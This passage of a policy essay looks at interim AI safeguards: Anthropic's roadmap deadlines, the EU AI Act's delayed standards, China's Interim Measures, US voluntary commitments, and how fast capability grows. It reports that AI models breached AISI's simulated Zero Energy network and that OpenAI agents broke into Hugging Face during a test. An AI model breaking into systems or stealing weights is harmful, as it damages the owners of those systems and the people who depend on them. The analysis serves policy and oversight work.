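| Google DeepMind's response plans, 2025 | Approved plan after an alert | None in the clause | Unclear | Depends on a model reaching the threshold |

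No company missed a calendar date set in these promises, but that is weak reassurance because so few of the promises had a date. The closest case is Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4. Anthropic withdrew it openly while all its models were still at ASL-2, so it broke no promise in force. But ASL-3 arrived before Anthropic had written the full ASL-4 standard, so the promise counts as missed, just as an extended date does. The commitment to pause was revised openly, and the stopgaps and the cyber threshold had no date to miss.

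Anthropic's red-teaming goal shows that a promise with a deadline can work. Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for such discoveries. It was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties run between April and September, and met the goal almost three months early.

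Anthropic judged its own success, and one narrow technical goal can't show how it would handle a deadline that conflicted with a major release. But the goal had a deadline, a measurable result and a comparison that outsiders could ask to see. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public targets, not hard commitments, and promises to avoid weakening them simply because it can't meet them. If it misses one, its next risk report must discuss the failure, but the policy doesn't require it to stop training or withdraw a model.

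## Governments' interim rules for AI

In July 2026 the European Union postponed its main safety requirements for high-risk AI, six days before the first of them were due to apply. The new dates are fixed, whereas China's 2023 rules on generative AI have "interim" in their title but no end date. The safety commitments that American AI companies made in 2023 also had no set end date and were to last until regulation replaced them.

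### The standards behind the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its detailed requirements on high-risk systems. These are either standalone systems for sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement (Annex III), or AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and toys (Annex I).

The Act states these requirements in broad terms. For example, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, but the Act leaves it to technical standards to define adequate oversight. EU product law has followed this pattern since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, and their experts draft it by consensus. The Commission then checks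 the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities treat its product as complying with the law.

Following a standard is voluntary. A company can show in other ways that it meets the Act's requirements, but it then has to defend its own interpretation of them.

The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first standard, on quality management at providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The original plan allowed 23 months for the whole set.

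The Commission's early start probably contributed to the delay. It made its request more than a year before the Act became law and had to issue an amended one in 2025. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* suggests other causes, though it doesn't measure how much any of them mattered: standards bodies are often short of money, industry members have an incentive to keep specifications loose, and few people know both the engineering and the law.

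Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gives the state of the main drafts on 10 July 2026:

| Subject | State in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management | Approved by member countries, with publication expected in the summer |
| Taxonomy | Public consultation until 16 July |
| Risk management | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | Public consultation until 30 July |
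| Logging | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | Consultation finished, comments under review before a new vote |
| Bias | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

In October, all of these standards except the one on quality management were still in development. Even that one gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it. The others still need responses to comments, a vote, publication and the Commission's assessment. Drafts that finished consultation in summer 2026 could plausibly complete these steps by the end of 2027. The drafts on bias and data quality, which cover some of the harms that most worry critics of automated hiring and benefit decisions, have less time.

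### From a readiness test to fixed dates

The Annex III duties were originally due on 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to tie both to the readiness of the standards. Under the proposal, the Annex III duties would apply six months after the Commission formally decided that companies had enough support, and the Annex I duties twelve months after. Either harmonised standards or the Commission's own guidelines could count as support. Without such a decision, the Annex III duties would still apply on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028.

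Parliament and the member states' governments dropped the readiness test and kept the two final dates. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Annex III duties now start 16 months later than planned and Annex I duties 12 months later. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out in its briefing *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that fixed dates give businesses more certainty but apply whether or not the standards exist.

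The readiness test could only have brought the duties forward from the dates that lawmakers adopted. If the Commission had decided on 1 March 2027 that the support was adequate, the Annex III duties would have started on 1 September 2027, three months sooner than they now will, and the Annex I duties on 1 March 2028, five months sooner. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to the Annex III date. An early decision was never very likely, because the Commission would have had to tell companies they were ready while many were complaining that they weren't. Lawmakers therefore gave up a small chance of earlier protection for dates that everyone could plan around.

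This default is stricter on paper, because the fuller requirements apply automatically even if the standards are late. But the Act already had the same default for August 2026, and lawmakers changed the date. The threat also falls on different people than it did in American waste law, where EPA could prevent a burial ban by finishing its own rules. In Europe, private committees have to finish the standards, but companies face the consequences if the committees don't. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) describes sustained industry pressure before the amendment. Some of the experts on the committees also come from industry, and the late standards gave their employers more time. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose, but the arrangement gave the experts little reason to hurry.

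A second postponement would need another law. The first took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, so a proposal to move the December 2027 date will probably have to be made by around April 2027. In the preamble to the 2026 amendment, lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have the supporting measures ready "in due time", but they set no deadline or penalty. If the committees are late again, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity.

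### Systems that never have to comply

The delay will affect some products long after 2027. If a company has lawfully put one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties apply, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030.

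If a company launches a tool for ranking job applicants in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028, only the competitor has to meet the Act's requirements on data, documentation and human oversight. The first company is exempt unless it significantly changes its tool's design. Under the original date, both tools would have had to comply. The postponement could therefore permanently exempt every unchanged Annex III system that reaches private customers between August 2026 and December 2027.

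The effect of the exemption depends on how regulators interpret a significant change. AI products change more often than bicycle helmets, and a company that replaces the model inside its hiring tool may well lose the exemption. But the rule also gives companies a reason to leave an old design alone, even where an update would make it safer. For products that keep the exemption, the existing arrangement continues by default, with no replacement date.

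### The arguments over the delay

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, argued that companies should have standards and guidelines before the duties apply. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her as saying, "This is not about backing down from the rules." The Commission also warned that applying the duties without this support would significantly raise compliance costs. Many member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, so companies might have had no regulator to consult.

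It goes too far to say that nobody can comply with a requirement that hasn't been specified. In Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort*, a member of the committee that writes the standards argues that companies should keep preparing, because the standards will make compliance clearer but not easier, and the Act doesn't require anyone to certify against them. The writer advises companies on AI compliance, and so has an interest in their continuing to prepare, but is right about the Act.

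The weaker version, about cost, is more convincing. A company that designs its own bias tests in 2026 may have to redo them when the standard comes out. Nuclear plant operators had a similar reason to wait when they didn't know which fire barriers would pass the tests. The Commission estimated that its whole package of changes would save between €297 million and €433 million. It didn't prepare a full impact assessment because, it said, the amendments were technical and there were no meaningful options to compare. But a shorter delay was an obvious alternative to postponing a safety requirement by 16 months, and a proper comparison would have weighed the savings against the harm that earlier duties might have prevented.

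Just Security argues against leaving the standards unwritten. Without an official specification, companies write their own definitions of adequate accuracy or human review, and courts may later treat those definitions as the meaning of the law. The article's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. No published standard defined an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the agency forced it to correct the system early.

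The article's American example is closer to an interim standard that outlived its purpose. US law forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities by race or sex, and federal guidelines from 1978 give the technical details for measuring those disparities. Officials wrote the guidelines with paper-and-pencil tests in mind, but employers now use machine-learning tools under the same guidelines. This is policy drift in Hacker's sense.

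This argument supports finishing the standards more than it supports starting the duties early. If the duties had applied in August 2026, companies would have certified their systems against their own definitions, and those definitions would have carried more legal weight than they do now. But companies would have had to write the definitions down, and a regulator could have asked to see them. During the delay, the Act doesn't require a company selling a hiring tool to private employers to produce that documentation.

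Finished standards may not remove companies' influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory, a lobbying watchdog, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for. The Commission answered that its officials follow the work closely as observers without a vote, and that it has no power over the technical content as long as the standard fits the law. It had earlier told the group that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In November 2026 Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Unlike a company's internal definition, though, a harmonised standard has to get through public consultation, national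 votes and a review by the Commission.

Nobody has shown that the postponement has injured anyone, which is unsurprising after a few months. The Dutch scandal shows how much damage an unchecked system can do, but it happened before the Act existed and involved a public agency, so it can't show how many such cases the August 2026 duties would have prevented.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

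The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. No harmonised standards cover them, but companies can follow a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for the most capable models.

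Under the Act, a company may rely on the code to show that it complies until a harmonised standard is available. The code therefore has no fixed end date. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested the standards that would replace it. If it requested them in January 2027 and the first took as long as the quality management standard, that first standard would appear in June 2030.

The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. Legally, however, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so a company that follows it has less protection if a regulator disagrees with its interpretation. This gives companies some reason to want harmonised standards. It is harder to say whether the public would gain from them, because nobody has drafted them. They could be stricter than the code, or a committee working by consensus could settle on something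 looser. The code may prove better, particularly if it is easier to revise as models change.

The 2026 amendment makes the code's position more settled but not permanent. It removes the Commission's power to give such codes general validity throughout the EU. It also requires the Commission to assess whether the code covers the law's obligations, publish that assessment, and keep checking whether the code is meeting its objectives. The amendment doesn't require anyone to replace the code, but these duties go beyond what Congress required of CPSC for cellulose insulation.

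### China's Interim Measures

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. The measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data and prevent illegal content. Those whose services could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Research and internal use are exempt if the public has no access to the service.

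The April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, while the milder final measures require providers to take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable. The measures don't promise a stricter version later, although starting with a milder one would suit an interim standard. They have no expiry date and name no successor, so they stay in force by default.

The word translated as "interim", *zanxing*, indicates that the authorities consider a rule provisional and may revise it once they have more experience. It doesn't set a time limit by itself, and such rules can last for decades. China collected value-added tax, one of its largest sources of revenue, under "interim regulations" from 1994 until a permanent law replaced them in January 2026.

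Chinese law limits how long some provisional rules can last. When a local government issues a rule because the local legislature isn't ready to act, the Legislation Law makes the rule expire by default after two years. To keep the measures longer, officials must ask the local people's congress to legislate. This limit doesn't apply to rules from national ministries and regulators such as the Cyberspace Administration. The agencies that issued the generative AI rules could have included a similar limit, but they didn't.

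The most likely replacement would be a general AI law. China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft of one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the plan for 2025. Officials may have decided that narrower rules on particular uses work better, in which case the Interim Measures would be part of a lasting system rather than a step toward fuller rules. "Interim" would then reflect the regulators' uncertainty in 2023 more than a plan to replace the measures. The measures contain no provision that would have ended them by late 2026.

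### The American commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, to protect unreleased model weights, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in 2024. The companies said they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect.

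The commitments set a condition for their replacement but no date, and they give nobody the job of deciding when the condition has been met. They also do not specify whose regulations count. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with testing for dangerous capabilities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. If the order had counted as the expected regulation, the commitments would have ended when it took effect, and nothing in them would have revived them after the order was revoked. The order probably never met the condition, because it mostly instructed federal agencies. A company could make a stronger case today that the European duties or California's law on frontier AI meet the condition, though neither covers all eight commitments.

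It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. Where they refer to particular models, they apply only to ones more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. If the benchmark remains the 2023 frontier, the commitments cover practically every leading model released since. If it moves as models improve, they may cover only the few that set a new record, leaving out a very capable model in second place.

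In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored the 16 companies' compliance with the eight commitments, applying a detailed rubric to the companies' public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

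A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence of protection, though the company may still have some. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, but they could have shared evidence through an auditor without telling attackers how their systems work. Outsiders get little reassurance from a promise they can't check. The study also predates the events of 2026, so it is weak evidence of how the same companies behave now.

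### The accord of September 2026

Regulation was expected to follow the 2023 commitments, but the next national step was another voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and in early October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

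The outside auditor could fix the main weakness that Wang and colleagues found, if auditors get enough access and publish enough of what they learn. The accord's six companies include xAI, which never signed the 2023 commitments, but not Microsoft, Amazon or Apple, which did.

The accord has no legal force, so it doesn't meet the condition for ending the 2023 commitments. Five of the six companies have now made both sets of promises. Whatever term the signatories had in mind, each company can follow the accord for as long as it chooses. If one dismisses its auditor, the government can criticise it publicly or ask Congress for a law, but it can't use the accord to get a court order requiring the company to hire another.

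## How far the regulatory record applies to AI safeguards

In the older cases, the hazard stayed roughly the same while regulators delayed. Cellulose insulation burns much as it did in 1978, and 15 ppm of brominated vegetable oil was as toxic in 2023 as in 1970. Unless sales grew, the tenth year of delay did about as much harm as the first. An AI safeguard can stay the same while the model it restrains, and the models that attackers use against it, become far more capable. The older record may therefore understate the harm a year of delay can do.

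The contrast holds for only some AI hazards. A hiring tool that ranks women too low does the same damage whether or not its underlying model can write software, so the EU's postponed duties for such tools resemble the older cases fairly closely. Growth in capability matters most where the danger comes from what a model can do, as with cyberattacks, weapons and the theft of model weights.

### How much capability can grow during a delay

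If a measure of capability doubles every d months, a delay of T months multiplies it by

2^(T/d).

During a 12-month delay, the measure grows 8-fold if it doubles every four months and 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven. Doubling the length of the delay squares the growth factor, so over 24 months the measure grows 64-fold at the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one.

The best-known doubling times are for a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would take. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, tracks time horizons for cyberattack skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives its own estimates of doubling times and calculates others from METR's tests on software tasks.

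| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's estimate of November 2025, cyber tasks | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | METR's software tasks, 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI's estimate of February 2026, cyber tasks since late 2024 | 5.9 times | 34 times |
| 4.2 months | METR's software tasks since late 2024 | 7.2 times | 53 times |
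| 4 months | The same, including Claude Mythos Preview | 8 times | 64 times |

The METR figures are reasonably robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is four months, the time horizon grows 8-fold in a year, and a 10% error in either direction would put that growth between 6.6-fold and 10-fold. The result could change if METR timed stronger experts on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

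It is less clear that four months is still right. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range. AISI has only six cyber tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

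Growth may have sped up since. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. That result comes from a different index and may not carry over to task length. But if a four-month doubling time fell to two months halfway through a year's delay, task length would grow about 23-fold instead of 8-fold.

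### Why task length is not risk

A model that can do tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, while agents do worse on messier work. Equal multiples of task length also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

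Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from real work at OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than METR's chart suggests, and slower growth. He is probably right that the horizons are shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. But the same data suggest that growth was still fast, at least at low success rates. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of tasks twice that long in October, so the length they could manage about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Naam bases his case for slower growth on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. That measure is more relevant to a company that wants reliable help, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need much less reliability.

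Risk can also jump when a model acquires the last skill an attack needs. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours. For a defender with that network, the risk from a model without safeguards rose from apparently negligible to serious within a few releases.

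The simulated network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off the models' own safeguards. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. The actual harm also depends on who has the model, how many of them want to attack, and what they can damage.

Safeguards may improve as well. If capability doubles every d months and the strength of safeguards doubles every s months, the gap between them grows by a factor of 2^(T/d − T/s) over a delay of T months. With d at four and s at six, a year's delay doubles the gap instead of multiplying it by eight. This only illustrates the logic, because capability and protection have no common unit, but AI does help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. A company can also keep strengthening its protections without changing its written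 policy, so the gap would grow eightfold only if the company did no more than the old text requires.

### Which explanations carry over

Missing evidence is at least as big a problem for AI as it was for food additives. FDA received studies on brominated vegetable oil within a few years because manufacturers had to supply them. AI companies hold much of the relevant evidence, and outsiders see what the companies choose to show. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence from their review. Anthropic said the data could help competitors speed up their research. That reason is plausible, and it will apply to most of the evidence that a demanding final standard would need.

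The evidence also goes out of date quickly, so a regulator that waits for settled evidence may never get it. The FDA had this problem with dyes, when its testing requirements rose faster than companies could finish the tests. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

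Investment in existing practice probably matters less for AI safeguards. A company can retrain a program that detects misuse without rebuilding a factory. Lock-in does occur in AI, and Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, give the example of CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform, which at one point was almost indispensable for training advanced models. But a company's own safeguards don't have to be compatible with anyone else's, so it can replace them without waiting for the rest of the industry. Security for model weights is harder to change because it affects data centers and the daily work of researchers.

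AI companies have a stronger reason to resist a final standard, because tighter controls can slow their research while competitors continue theirs. This reason applies even to a company that has spent almost nothing on the interim standard, so Pierson's account of path dependence doesn't really cover it.

A rich company should be able to fix a staff shortage more easily than OSHA can. OpenAI increased the working time it devoted to safety and alignment by 77% between January and September 2026. That figure measures effort, not how much stronger the safeguards became. The same staff could have been building more capable models, so a company that assigns them to safety gives up some progress on capabilities.

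The most reassuring explanation, that the interim standard was adequate all along, is the one that applies least well to AI safeguards. Insulation that was safe enough in 1990 was probably still safe enough in 2000, but a safeguard that withstood every attack in 2026 may not withstand the models of 2027. A year without a known incident is therefore weak evidence that the next year will be safe.

Inaction is even easier when a company sets its own replacement date. When FDA and EPA missed dates that Congress had set, advocates could take them to court. A company that extends its own date keeps the money it saves, decides whether its reasons are good enough, and usually faces little risk of a lawsuit. It does risk its reputation, and it has a direct interest in protecting its model weights from theft, but these incentives may not reflect the full harm that a weak safeguard could do to other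 people.

### Reasons AI safeguards might do better

Companies can revise a policy in weeks. Anthropic changed its framework in February, April and July 2026, whereas OSHA took more than seven years on average per standard. This speed is an advantage when the danger changes every few months, but it also makes a safeguard easier to weaken. Anthropic's revisions included dropping its general commitment to pause.

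Incidents can also bring a quick response. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI reports that its safety work grew noticeably faster after its response. But companies can only respond to what they notice. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company may not find out for months, and it can't get the copy back. Even after a quick first response, a permanent fix can take much longer. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry led to new rules in 1980, yet some plants were still relying on fire watches decades later.

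A final standard can also come too early. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, point out that specific rules quickly become outdated and can encourage companies to tick boxes. They recommend that regulators start mainly with broad principles, such as requiring companies to develop and deploy models safely, and add more specific rules over time. A detailed network standard written in early 2026 might well have required defenses like Zero Energy's, which two models had defeated by December. On this view, some delay in writing the details is sensible, provided someone checks in the meantime whether the principles are working.

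### Whether imperfect safeguards help or displace better ones

The case for acting now is that the alternative is often nothing. Mueller and Yoo defend voluntary technical standards as a "second-best" approach. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz's "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting a workable arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They argue that the people who write such standards work close to the technology, can respond quickly, and can try several approaches at once. They also argue that standards can cross borders more easily than laws. They accept that the standards aren't binding and that industry may capture the process, but think good design and government support can limit both problems. The bicycle helmet law fits this argument, because Congress adopted existing voluntary standards at once and CPSC used them to develop a better one within four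 years.

The opposite worry is that an imperfect safeguard relieves the pressure for a better one. Soft-drink companies cited the FDA's interim permission as proof that their additive was safe. Employers who had adapted to an exemption from state health-plan rules found it easy to defend. The White House's voluntary AI commitments of 2023 were supposed to last until regulation replaced them. An executive order later that year imposed some reporting requirements, but President Trump revoked it in 2025, and the 2026 accord is again voluntary. This sequence doesn't prove that the voluntary commitments displaced regulation, because Congress might have passed nothing without them.

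Schuett and colleagues' plan shows how displacement could happen without anyone intending it. The plan depends on close oversight by regulators and third parties, and on governments urgently building their own expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators currently know too little. If governments adopt the principles but never build the expertise, companies will continue to interpret the principles for themselves.

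Much of the disagreement is about how long an interim safeguard delays the final one. Suppose the yearly risk is 10 units with no safeguard, 6 with an interim one and 2 with the final one. Without an interim safeguard, pressure for action brings the final one after two years. If adopting the interim safeguard delays the final one by a year, total risk over the first three years is 18 units, compared with 22 without it. In this example, the interim safeguard is worth having unless it delays the final one by more than two years.

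If all of these risks double every year, the same one-year postponement makes the interim safeguard the worse choice, with 42 units of risk compared with 38 without it, because the delay now falls in the most dangerous year. The numbers are invented, and real risk may grow more slowly or not at all. But they show why someone who expects rapid progress can reasonably worry about displacement that would hardly matter for insulation. They also show that an interim safeguard is clearly worth adopting if it doesn't postpone the final one.

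### One security safeguard under three defaults

Suppose a law lets a company operate a powerful model from 1 January 2027 under an interim security standard. Staff must sign in with passkeys, and the company must fix known weaknesses within a week. The company must meet the final standard by 1 January 2028 but is a year late. The final standard requires fixes within hours, no internet access for systems that don't need it, and a test in which an independent team uses the strongest available models to try to steal the weights.

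| Default | From 1 January 2028 | Who bears most of the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | The company carries on under the interim standard | People whom a stolen model could harm |
| Expiry of the permission | The company takes the model out of service | The company and its customers |
| Expiry of the restriction, if the law otherwise allows the model | No security standard applies | People whom a stolen model could harm, now without even the interim protection |
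| Stricter default | The model may run only on an isolated network at the company's own sites | The company, and customers who relied on remote access |

In a hypothetical case, the final standard costs a company $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 1%. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Under a continuation default, a year's delay saves the company $300 million and adds $100 million to its expected losses, a net gain of $200 million, while everyone else's expected losses rise by $1 billion. If the permission expires instead and the model earns $400 million a month, the company loses more revenue from one month out of service than it would save from a year's delay.

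Growth in attackers' capabilities could eventually change the company's mind under a continuation default as well. By the end of the extra year, attackers' models might handle tasks 64 times as long as when the interim standard began if task length doubles every four months, or 11 times as long if it doubles every seven. If that raised the yearly chance of theft to 9% under the interim standard, while the final standard still held it to 1%, delay would add $400 million a year to the company's expected losses and $4 billion a year to everyone else's. The company would then have reason to finish the work even without a penalty.

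The tougher defaults also have drawbacks. Withdrawing a model also takes it from people who use it to defend their own systems, and a government that relies on the model may not carry out a threat to withdraw it. If the company is ready but the regulator hasn't organised the test, the company and its customers suffer for the regulator's delay, as could happen under the EU's fixed dates.

All of this assumes that the company can't move the date. If the safeguard and its deadline exist only in the company's own policy, the company can extend the deadline the day before it arrives, which in practice turns every other default into a continuation default. A law could allow extensions only when the existing safeguard passes a new test against current models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has recommended that US agencies set up processes for re-testing AI systems as they change.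 The extension test would also have to be repeated when attackers' models improve, even if the company's own system hadn't changed.
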